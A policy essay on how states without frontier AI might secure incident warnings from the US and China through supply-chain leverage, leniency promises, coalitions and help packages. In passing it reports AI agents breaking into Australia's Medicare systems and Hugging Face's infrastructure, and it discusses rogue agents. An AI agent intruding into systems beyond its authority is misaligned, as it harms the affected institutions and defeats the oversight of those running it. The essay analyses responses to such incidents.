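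## What can states without frontier AI offer in return for warnings?

Countries without frontier AI have little compute or expertise that the United States or China needs, but they have other things that AI companies depend on. One Dutch company makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korea makes most of the fast memory used with them. Other countries have cheap power, minerals, rich customers or records of what a foreign model did inside their networks.

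Researchers often call these countries middle powers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as one that hosts no frontier developer but can influence how companies deploy their models, through its market, its regional influence or its rules. To get a warning in exchange for an asset, such a country needs the frontier state to value the asset. It also has to be able to withhold it from a state that stays silent, and to afford doing so. Few assets pass all three tests:

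| Asset | Value to a frontier state | Can the holder tie it to a warning? | Cost to the holder of withholding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines and advanced chips | Very high | Hardly, because American export rules reach many of them | Very high |
| Sites and power for data centres | High for companies, disputed in Washington | Yes, for new projects | Lost investment |
| Critical minerals | High until buyers find other suppliers | Clumsily, because mines and contracts run for years | Lost exports |
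| Access to a market | Depends on its size | Easily for companies, less so for governments | Loss of the best models |
| Attack records and intelligence | Moderate, sometimes high | Yes, case by case | Low, unless partners stop sharing too |
| Restraint after a warning | Moderate | Yes | Anger at home |

### The Dutch test case

The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. It is the only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and its only competitor in the next-best type is Japan's Nikon. This makes ASML the asset most likely to give a smaller country power over a frontier state.

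Dylan, a former policy lead at the UK's AI Security Institute, tests this idea in the blog post *Challenges to Chokepoints*, drawing on interviews with former senior American and Dutch officials about the talks of 2022–24. In those talks, the United States pressed the Netherlands to stop selling the next-best chipmaking machines to China. At first sight, the Dutch had some bargaining power. The United States restricted its own equipment makers first, partly to win the Dutch over. Dutch controls followed eight months later, and ASML kept shipping the machines to China until January 2024.

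But Washington could have ended the sales at any time. A US rule lets it control foreign goods made with American technology, and ASML uses a lot of that technology, including a light source built in San Diego. One former official called the rule a "pistol on the table". The Biden administration held back mainly because it valued its alliances, and none of the American interviewees mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

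Former officials may be reluctant to admit that a small ally worried them. The Dutch were also resisting an expensive demand, so the case doesn't show whether they could obtain a modest promise to warn. Still, Dylan's three conditions for real leverage look hard to meet. The frontier state must have no easy substitute, it must lose more than the supplier does if supplies stop, and the supplier must be able to withstand retaliation. The Netherlands clearly met only the first. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea would find retaliation even harder to withstand, because they rely on the United States for their defence.

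The Netherlands could try an offer to China instead. China has been unable to buy ASML's best chipmaking machines since 2019, and would probably want them more than any compute Europe could spare. But the United States could block that sale too, so the Dutch government can't offer them. It also can't credibly threaten to withhold what the United States most needs.

Governments also have less control over these assets than a map of the industry suggests. The number of machines ASML sold to China in 2023 surprised the Dutch government. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) count nine positions in the AI supply chain for companies based in Switzerland, but only one for activity on Swiss soil. For Vietnam, they count one for local companies and four for activity in the country. They caution that neither having a company based in a country nor hosting its activity is enough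 to give a government control.

*AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance based on a June 2026 workshop, warns that a country may be able to use its minerals as leverage only once before buyers turn to other suppliers. Incidents will keep happening, so a threat that works only once is a poor way to secure a warning each time.

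According to the same memo, governments could instead use this leverage to keep their access to frontier models. At the time of the workshop, they worried much more about depending on American AI than about rogue agents, which seemed a remote threat. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) likewise recommends supply-chain positions mainly as protection against being cut off. The Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins have since made rogue agents seem less remote, but a government with only one strong source of leverage would probably still use it to secure access.

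### Australia's bargaining position

In September 2026 Australia had some influence over American AI companies because two large data centre projects needed government approval. *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes both projects. OpenAI and its Australian partner NextDC still needed the state of New South Wales to approve a 612-megawatt data centre in Sydney. Anthropic's local partner wanted to build a data centre more than three times as large in Queensland, which required approval from the state and the federal Foreign Investment Review Board.

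After the Medicare break-in, experts told Reuters that planners might give more weight to a company's "social licence", meaning whether it benefits the surrounding community. The chair of a New South Wales inquiry into data centres said the state should consider the social harms of the technology in its decisions. Separately, Information Age's *Australian data centre builds face Trump tax threat* (2026) reports that 595 public submissions opposed the Queensland project or asked for a delay, and only two clearly supported it.

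The government had an obvious chance to use this influence. In early September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met Sam Altman in California to discuss working together on advanced models, according to *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (Pearlman, 2026). OpenAI's security team already knew about the Medicare break-in, but the government did not. No public evidence shows whether Altman knew. If approval of the Sydney site had depended on prompt disclosure, OpenAI's staff would have had a strong reason to make sure that he knew and told Marles.

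A condition like this has to be set before approval. Closing a running data centre would hurt the Australians who use it, so a threat to close it is less credible once it is built. Hybrid Horizons' *Australia’s AI Strategy Is Australia* describes how Andrew Charlton, an Australian assistant minister, draws a similar lesson from the country's gas industry. Australia reserved some of its gas for domestic use a decade after the export boom had raised domestic prices. But Canberra alone couldn't have imposed the condition on OpenAI, because the Sydney decision was the state government's to make.

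Turning OpenAI away would not have put much pressure on the US government either. On 20 November President Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad, and complained about Google's plans to spend $15 billion on three in Finland. If he means it, Australia would be doing what he wants by refusing OpenAI. Marles replied that American companies want Australian sites because keeping everything in one country is risky. He may be right about the companies, but a government warning would have to come from Washington.

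Australia also has a lot to lose in a quarrel with Washington. Its universities, government agencies and health systems have built American models deeply into their work, according to the Queensland University of Technology's *The US government can shut off access to AI at will*. When Washington restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models on 12 June, Australians lost Claude Fable 5 the same evening (ASPI Strategist's *Not at the frontier, but at least Australian*). The country's electronic intelligence agency had negotiated access to the more restricted Mythos to look for weaknesses in Australian systems (ASPI Strategist's *As Trump restricts frontier AI, Australia needs options*). Australia would be worse at finding the weaknesses that a runaway agent might use if it provoked the United States into withdrawing that access.

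Information would cost less to offer. Australian server logs add little to what OpenAI knows about its own agent, but the US government would want to hear about a Chinese model inside an Australian network. Australia could propose that the two governments warn each other about any AI incident they discover, whichever country the model came from. It couldn't convincingly threaten to withhold such information, because it depends on American intelligence in return.

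Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for grant proposals, suggests that middle powers could also test models independently or verify agreements as neutral parties. Australia could do the testing, but China would be unlikely to see it as neutral because it is a US ally.

### Promising not to punish

A country can also promise to treat any state that warns it promptly more leniently. It might rule out sanctions, avoid public blame or limit the compensation it seeks. This reduces the consequences a state faces for disclosing an incident, instead of adding a reward. The country can make such a promise without chips or American permission.

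The frontier state in the earlier examples loses 50 by disclosing an incident and needs a reward of more than 33.5. Suppose 15 of the 50 comes from sanctions, criticism and claims by countries without frontier AI. How much their leniency helps depends on who gets it:

| Who gets leniency? | Loss from reporting | Loss if caught hiding | Reward must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 | 55 | 33.5 |
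| Every state, even one that hid the incident | 35 | 40 | 23 |
| Only a state that reports promptly | 35 | 55 | 18.5 |
| Only a state that reports promptly, but it gives the promise a 50% chance of holding | 42.5 | 55 | 26 |

The remaining loss of 35 includes exposed secrets, blame at home and retaliation by the other frontier state. A promise from Australia, for example, would not stop China from retaliating against the United States.

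Australia's reaction to the Medicare break-in suggests that governments would struggle to keep quiet about an incident. When Albanese announced the break-in, he said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). Toby Walsh, a prominent AI researcher, told Reuters that Australia would prosecute humans who did the same. Australians were already wary of AI. In a June poll cited by Pearlman, 64% thought that its risks outweighed its benefits. The break-in did no known harm and OpenAI reported it itself, so an attack that closed a hospital would presumably cause much more anger.

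In practice, though, Australia has so far been fairly lenient. Albanese said the break-in was not malicious, and much of his criticism was about how long OpenAI took to reveal it. Information Age reported that he did not answer directly when asked on 10 November whether the company had escaped charges because it hadn't broken the law. He would have had less to criticise if OpenAI had disclosed the break-in as soon as it found it.

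The three promises would not be equally easy to keep:

- **Sanctions.** Governments control these, but many of them imposed travel bans after South Africa reported Omicron. No government should promise to leave an unsafe model running in its hospitals. It could promise that any restriction will be temporary and will end once the model is safe.
- **Public blame.** A minister can stay silent, but opposition parties, journalists and victims won't. The government's messages about the Medicare case became public because a senator asked for them, according to Information Age. Potential victims also need to know enough to protect themselves. Waiting a few weeks before naming the state responsible is more realistic than never naming it.
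- **Liability.** A minister generally can't cancel a patient's right to sue, so this promise would need a law passed in advance, perhaps with a public fund to pay victims. It would mostly protect the developer. That might make the developer readier to tell its own government, but it does less for a government deciding whether to warn others.

### Would a coalition hold together?

The Lowy Institute's *Australia wants to regulate AI the way it tamed social media* argues that AI companies can easily ignore one country's rules but not a bloc's. Suppose a reporting rule costs a company 4 units a year to follow, and the company earns 2 units a year in Australia. It would do better to leave. If five similar countries adopt the same rule and accept the same reports, leaving would lose the company 10 units of earnings to save 4, so it would stay. This works only if the rules are nearly identical,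 because five different rules could cost five times as much to follow.

A large market can give a state bargaining power, as the European Union shows. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) notes that the EU brought in its data protection law and the AI Act despite American opposition. It also notes that the United States threatened tariffs against countries that refused to drop their digital services taxes, and argues that a coalition's measure would be much harder to veto than one country's. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that democracies allow into their markets only AI services that meet verifiable safety standards. Those standards could include prompt incident reporting.

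A coalition would find it harder to use its markets against a government. To punish Washington for withholding a warning, it would have to shut out every American model, which would deprive its own hospitals and businesses of their best tools and hurt companies that had no part in the incident. A threat to take a narrower step, such as leaving American models out of new public contracts, would be more credible but would put less pressure on Washington.

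Some writers want the coalition to pool its supply-chain positions as well. In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj accepts that ASML alone gave the Netherlands almost no leverage, but suggests combining it with Korean memory, Japanese equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British security expertise to gain access to American models. Trying this would cost far less than the $500 billion that Anton Leicht estimates for building a frontier laboratory outside the United States. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) favors building the models instead, and notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. If that plan succeeded, its members would have incidents of their own to report and could exchange warnings with other frontier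 states.

The main doubt is whether members would stay. In the five-country example, the company still follows the rule if two countries leave, since the other three markets are worth 6 to it and the rule costs 4. If a third leaves, the remaining two are worth only 4, so the company no longer gains by following the rule. Washington would therefore need to win over three members, and it has a lot to offer each of them. According to the Stanford memo, Washington would probably prefer separate deals that prevent an independent bloc from forming.

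The United States already leads its own coalition, a semiconductor alliance called Pax Silica. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) argues that the alliance creates a hierarchy among its members. The paper also reports that in August a draft American letter warned 35 countries, all of which had joined the alliance or signed a related statement, that they couldn't also join China's AI framework.

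A country that left a coalition for a private deal with Washington could quickly lose the access it was promised, and that risk might help keep the coalition together. Anthropic extended Mythos to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries less than two weeks before Washington ordered it to cut off all foreign access.

Washington would give up less by sharing warnings than by guaranteeing access to its best models, so it would have less reason to break up a group that asked only for warnings. Smaller groups might also hold together better, though they have less market power. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) favours partnerships between countries with complementary strengths.

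So far, governments have mostly made declarations. Pearlman reports that in September Australia, Singapore and more than 20 other countries backed a call by the leaders of Finland and Norway for control of frontier models. In November, Japan and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) issued a joint statement about preserving a choice of technology providers. Neither seems to commit anyone to act against a state that hides an incident.

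A coalition may be most useful for promising not to punish states that report. If ten countries were equally responsible for the 15 units of punishment in the earlier example, Australia's promise alone would lower the necessary reward by 1.5 units, and a joint promise would lower it by all 15. But if one member punished a state for reporting, the others' promises would be less believable next time.

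### Offers and threats

States can use most of these assets as either an offer or a threat. Australia could speed up data centre approvals for a company that reports incidents, or block them for one that doesn't.

Washington tends to respond to pressure with threats. In the same week that OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the White House criticised an Australian plan to fine social media companies that don't let users switch off algorithmic feeds. It grouped the fines with digital services taxes (Stan (2026), in *White House warns Australia over social media algorithm rules carrying A$109M fines*). Some Republicans had already called for retaliation over new Australian charges on technology companies (Gao (2026), in *Why some US Republicans want to punish Australia over new charges*).

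It is less clear how often Washington carries out such threats. New American tariffs hit Australia and other countries in July, but the stated reason was forced labour (Associated Press, *US tariff hikes linked to claims of foreign forced labor*, 2026). *Australia sees no threat to US ties after White House criticism* (Jose, 2026) reported that the Australian government said it saw no risk to the relationship. In November, around the time of Trump's visit to Manila, the Philippines declined for now to sign an American data-centre deal, and it is too early to know whether it will face any consequences.

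In 2020, Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origins of COVID-19. China then went beyond threats, putting heavy tariffs on Australian barley and wine and restricting other imports. It gave other reasons for these measures, but few Australians believed them. A country that publicly demanded an explanation for a Chinese AI incident could expect something similar.

There is less evidence about offers. In 2022 the United States accepted costs for its own equipment makers to win Dutch cooperation, and Australia's intelligence agency negotiated access to Mythos. Forethought, a research organisation, advises middle powers to make use of the United States' need for their help to beat China. An ally could ask for a promise of incident warnings in return, perhaps as a clause in a chip-supply agreement. It would have to ask before helping, since the United States has little reason to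 offer anything for help it already receives.

In a speech on 24 November, Australia's foreign minister, Penny Wong, welcomed AI investment on terms that suit Australians and called for countries to cooperate "when things go wrong", according to Xinhua's *AI transforming foundations of global power* (2026). She does not appear to have made one depend on the other.

If a country offered to help the United States beat China, Beijing would be less willing to warn that country about incidents. Australia, for example, might hear about accidents at OpenAI sooner if it made such an offer, but it might hear about accidents at Alibaba later.

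## Can assistance persuade other states to report incidents with deployed or open-weight models?

People all over the world use American and Chinese models, so a hospital in Kenya or a telephone company in India may notice a dangerous fault before the developer does. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), for example, described the July break-in in detail while the company still didn't know which model was behind it. When something similar happens in a country without frontier AI, its government has to decide whether to report an incident that it probably can't explain or fix.

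Outside help should persuade these states more than it would a frontier state, because they have the evidence and someone abroad has the remedy, much as African governments had meningitis cases and needed vaccine. The poor state in the earlier examples reports if a reward and outside help are together worth more than 5.5 units. Suppose a faulty model would do 20 units of harm there, and the developer's fix would prevent 15. Because there is a 30% chance that the incident would come out anyway, only 70% of that benefit, or 10.5 units, counts in favour of reporting now. That is almost twice what the state needs, so it would report without a reward.

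This assumes that somebody can fix the model, which depends on who runs it.

### Models that the developer still runs

A hosted model runs on computers that its developer controls, and customers reach it through an app or a programming interface. The developer can block a single harmful account or change the model for every customer at once. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites OpenAI, which dealt with a problem in 2025 by restoring an earlier version of a model. A report from Nairobi could protect a hospital in Texas within hours, so the developer and the US government have their own reason to welcome it.

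Often the Kenyan hospital could write to the developer itself. Its government becomes useful when the fault is apparent only from comparing several hospitals, each of which might blame its own staff. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found no body whose job is to combine such reports. Every reporting duty it recorded requires one organisation to report on matters within its own control.

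A developer can quickly stop almost any fault by switching the service off, but the reporting state may not want that, because a hospital that depends on the model might lose more from the shutdown than from the fault. An offer of help should therefore include an earlier version of the model or a substitute.

### Models that nobody can recall

The developer of an open-weight model has much less to offer. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that the developer can't see how people use their copies and can't recall them, and that a correction works only where users choose to install it. If a model turns out to be too dangerous after release, they expect the response to come from the wider ecosystem. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, which develops the open-weight GLM models and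 so has no commercial reason to exaggerate this problem.

Websites that distribute models can do a little more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that Hugging Face and GitHub can remove versions modified for harmful purposes. Removal makes new copies harder to find but doesn't stop existing ones from running. Users may also not know whom to ask for help, because several companies in different countries may have altered a model before it reached them. A Brazilian official with a malfunctioning version of Qwen might have to choose between the local firm that installed it, the company that modified it and Alibaba, which developed the original.

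Help therefore has to take other forms, such as software that detects the model's activity on a network, patches for the weaknesses it exploits, and engineers to repair the damage. If these prevent 6 of the 20 units of harm instead of 15, only 4.2 counts in favour of reporting now, so partners would have to add a reward of more than 1.3.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change it? | The developer, for every customer | Each user, for their own copy |
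| Who has records of its use? | Mostly the developer | Whoever runs the copy |
| What help is useful? | A patch, an earlier version or a block on an account | Detection tools, defences and repairs |
| Who can give that help? | The developer | Anyone with the skills and hardware |
| Can the developer cut off the reporting state? | Yes | No |
| Extra reward needed in the example | None | More than 1.3 |

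A state that needs help with an incident involving an open-weight model doesn't have to depend on the frontier state where the incident began. A university in Singapore, for example, can examine a Chinese open-weight model without Beijing's permission. Open-weight models are also good enough for many important uses. In November 2025 they were less than a year behind the best closed models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

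### How ready are other states to report?

In most states, hospitals and power companies have no reliable way to tell the government about an AI incident. The mapping of middle powers looked for any provision on reporting serious incidents, including recommendations and unfinished plans.

| What the jurisdiction has | Number out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Any reporting provision of its own | 10 |
| A channel designed for AI incidents, at least on paper | 5 |
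| A deadline in hours or days | 3 |
| A binding duty on companies that provide AI models | 1 |

Of the ten jurisdictions without a provision of their own, France and Germany are covered by EU law. The other eight are Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. The five with AI channels are the EU, Japan, Brazil, Kenya and Singapore, but Kenya's and Singapore's aren't operating yet. Only the EU, India and Brazil set deadlines, and Brazil's 72-hour deadline applies only to AI used in its courts.

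The last row matters less than it seems to. The provider of a hosted model is usually abroad, so when an incident is first seen in a hospital, the useful reporting duty is the hospital's. Outside the EU, most existing provisions concern users of AI, such as banks and public bodies. But many are voluntary, and 19 of the 27 provisions in the mapping have no stated consequence for failing to report.

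India, Israel and South Korea send AI reports through existing channels for matters like cyberattacks and financial crime. This avoids building a new system, but AI incidents must then meet the older channels' conditions for reporting. Even a serious AI failure may not qualify if it leaks no personal data, interrupts no service and involves no suspicious payment.

India's telecom rules give operators six hours to report a security incident, a tighter deadline than any in the EU's AI Act. But Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, show that the rules cover only cybersecurity risks. If an AI system that manages network traffic gradually gives one region too little capacity, with no attacker involved, the rules don't require the operator to report it.

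Agarwal, who works for India's telecommunications department, and Nene recommend widening the definition of an incident, requiring reports of high-risk AI failures and having an existing technical body collect the reports. They also recommend some liability protection for companies that report in good faith. Their very broad definition would cover biased promotional offers as well as failed emergency calls. That may suit a national database, but an agency would have to pick out the few cases worth sending abroad.

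Reporting to other countries is no better developed. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses 24 countries, including the United States and China, using public documents. The conference is a Beijing-based organisation, and many Chinese companies contributed to the report. It counts the countries with "relatively stable arrangements" for each task:

- 16 for spotting and monitoring signs of risk;
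- 7 for cross-border notification, shared case studies and joint exercises;
- 6 for reporting incidents and near misses;
- 5 for governing data, supply chains and open-source AI.

At least nine of these countries can therefore monitor risks but have no established way to warn others. The true position may be worse, since a published procedure doesn't show that anyone responds when contacted. The sample also includes only three lower-middle-income or low-income countries (Egypt, Ethiopia and India), so it provides little evidence about the states that would need the most help.

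### A package of help

A workable offer would have four parts. The first three have to be in place before an incident, and the fourth begins when the state reports one.

Investigators need testing tools to tell whether a faulty model or a careless user caused an incident. A set of standard tasks with known answers, run on each version of a model, would often be enough. The tasks should be in local languages, because a fault may not appear in English.

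**Compute for forensic work.** Hugging Face first tried to analyse its break-in with leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. This helped it work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without sending the stolen credentials in those records outside the company. Hugging Face advises others to have such a model tested and ready before an incident. A commenter on its post thought that four of Nvidia's small Spark machines could run GLM-5.2 for this work. Even many times that amount of compute would be tiny compared with the hundreds of thousands of chips that China has been reluctant to import.

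In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper for the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, Stauffacher (2026) warns that donated hardware is useless without electricity, network connections and engineers to run it. Higher salaries abroad also draw away the people a country has trained. Partners would do better to pay for permanent posts in a national response team than for short workshops.

The developer and its government would guarantee a response time, for example by promising to acknowledge a report within two hours and give a first diagnosis within a day. If they missed a deadline, the reporting state could send its evidence to every other country in the scheme. That would embarrass the developer and bring in other people who might be able to help.

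An invented case shows how the parts fit together. Several Kenyan hospitals use an assistant based on an American hosted model.

1. **Hour 0.** A pharmacist in Kisumu sees that the assistant has recommended ten times the correct dose of a child's medicine. She stops the order and tells the health ministry.
2. **Hour 5.** A hospital in Mombasa reports a similar error. The national response team notices that both hospitals use the same model and tells all its users to check doses by hand.
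3. **Hour 9.** The team runs 200 old patient notes, without names, through the assistant. It gets the dose wrong in 14 of the 60 notes that mix Swahili and English, and in none of the 140 that are entirely in English.
4. **Hour 10.** The team sends the failed cases and the model's version number to the developer and to a US government contact point.
5. **Hour 12.** The developer's duty engineer acknowledges the report.
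6. **Hour 20.** The engineer reproduces the error, traces it to an update from nine days earlier and restores the previous version for every customer.
7. **Hour 22.** The Kenyan team repeats its test and finds no wrong doses.
8. **Day 3.** The developer warns customers in Tanzania and Uganda who used the faulty version.

Neither side could easily have done this alone, because the developer might not have tested notes that mix Swahili and English, and the Kenyan team couldn't see the update history.

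Suppose instead a Kenyan software company had downloaded a Chinese open-weight model and adapted it for the hospitals. The first three steps would be the same. But the Chinese developer could only publish a corrected model, which the software company would have to adapt, test and install again in each hospital. A full repair could take weeks, and clinics with copies from elsewhere might never hear about the corrected model. The best immediate help might be a simple program that checks every recommended dose against a standard table, because it works whichever model the clinic uses.

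### Who already provides this help?

Existing programmes supply pieces of the package, but none appears to guarantee a response.

| Part | Existing source | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Testing tools | Joint tests by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of national testing bodies | Many countries have no testing body |
| Forensic compute | National schemes such as the IndiaAI Mission, which provides public computing power | They serve one country and were not designed for incidents |
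| Training | National computer incident response teams, which the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, encourages countries to set up | They deal mainly with cyberattacks |
| Response time | None apparent | No developer or government has to answer |

The ITU's work is probably the easiest to build on. Agarwal and Nene suggest extending its support for response teams to AI failures that aren't cyberattacks. The teams already have contacts abroad and are used to urgent messages, but they would need people who understand AI models.

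Other UN efforts have so far been less practical. The General Assembly passed a resolution on building AI capacity in July 2024, and governments held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva two years later. These give states places to negotiate a package, but neither supplies engineers. The World Health Organization's Polaris II exercise is a better practical model. In April 2026, several countries used it to rehearse sharing information and moving staff during an outbreak.

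China is also building its own institution. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose aims include safe and fair AI development. It could become a source of help with Chinese models. But the draft American letter that told 35 countries not to join China's AI framework suggests Washington might make them choose between American and Chinese help, and a hospital system that uses both GPT and Qwen would need both.

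### Reasons to keep quiet

Many incidents will go unnoticed, whatever the reward for reporting them. Australia missed the Medicare break-in, and poorer countries will probably miss more. Open-weight models are especially hard to track because no developer holds central records. Tse and colleagues suggest watching for misuse of similar hosted models and monitoring the modified versions that people publish, but they acknowledge that these methods leave large gaps.

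Free detection tools should help these countries. Malani and Laxminarayan expected governments to cut their own surveillance spending when subsidized, but a country that spends almost nothing on detecting AI incidents can't cut much.

Fear of losing services or investment is harder to address. A developer might withdraw from a small market after an embarrassing report, or an investor might build a data centre in a country that reports less. No such case is publicly known, but Australians lost access to Claude Fable 5 within hours of an American order in June, so a state could easily believe the threat. If this fear raised the reporting state's loss from 10 to 20, reward and help together would have to be worth more than 12.5 for it to report. The developer's fix contributes only 10.5, so the state would stay silent unless partners added more than 2.

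Confidential reports would reduce this fear. The developer could also promise to keep the service running for a fixed period after any report made in good faith. An open-weight model would remain available because nobody can take the copies away, but a report could still put off investors.

Officials may also not report an incident because they expect nobody to act on it. Agarwal and Nene list this sense of futility as a barrier to reporting, along with fear of reprisals and resentment of others who use shared information without contributing any. They draw mostly on studies of cybersecurity and medicine, because there is little research on AI reporting. The worry seems justified for a fault that appears only in Swahili, since a developer with few Kenyan customers has little commercial reason to fix it quickly. A guaranteed response is therefore most valuable to the countries that developers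 are most likely to ignore. Partners can also direct the help to the state that reported, which the influenza framework mostly fails to do with its vaccine.

Who should pay for detection tools is less obvious. Better detection abroad would also make it harder for a frontier state to hide its own incidents, so the tools are a good investment for Japan or Australia. The United States and China would learn about faults in their companies' models sooner, but they would also be paying to make their own incidents harder to hide.

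### Is access the price of joining a treaty?

Stauffacher argues that no binding agreement on extreme AI risks will win broad support unless it includes access to the technology. He proposes strict international rules only for the very largest models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ calculations and clearly more capable than earlier ones. Countries would cooperate voluntarily on matters like testing methods and report formats, and decide everything else for themselves.

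In return for the strict rules, countries without frontier AI would get help with adapting open models, shared regional computing centres, and publicly funded open models such as Switzerland's Apertus. Stauffacher thinks the rules would otherwise look like an attempt by the leaders in AI to stop others from catching up. He notes that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belong to none of the major international initiatives on AI governance.

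Stauffacher's precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which paired limits on nuclear weapons with a promise to share peaceful nuclear technology. Almost every country joined, which suggests that a promise of access can persuade states to sign. But many in the Global South think the promise was poorly kept, and that perception gives governments a reason to ask for a firmer commitment next time. Stauffacher wants the access to be "real, funded, and early".

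The nuclear notification convention is evidence against the broad form of Stauffacher's claim. It has more than 130 parties, though it offers them no technology. Countries without reactors gave up little by joining and gained the right to be warned. An AI treaty that only required such countries to pass on warnings could be equally attractive. His argument is stronger for a treaty that would restrict what they may build later.

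A treaty between the United States and China alone would cover most frontier developers. Broad membership matters more for incidents first seen in other countries, because those countries would have no duty to report them unless they joined.

Access may persuade a country to join without persuading it to report incidents. If partners would withdraw access only after catching a poor state hiding an incident, that state would have to value access at more than about 18 to report, compared with 5.5 for a reward given for reporting. Access is therefore better suited to persuading countries to join, and quick help with the incident is better suited to getting them to report.

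Stauffacher prefers access through adapted open models, but this would leave more countries with systems that no developer can repair for them. Relying on hosted models has dangers too. Stauffacher describes how attacks on data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 disrupted banks, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the conflict.

His regional computing centres could reduce both problems. If one centre in East Africa ran an open-weight model for hospitals in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, its engineers could correct a fault for all of them at once, and no foreign company could switch the model off. But all the hospitals would lose the model if the centre failed, so they would need a backup elsewhere.
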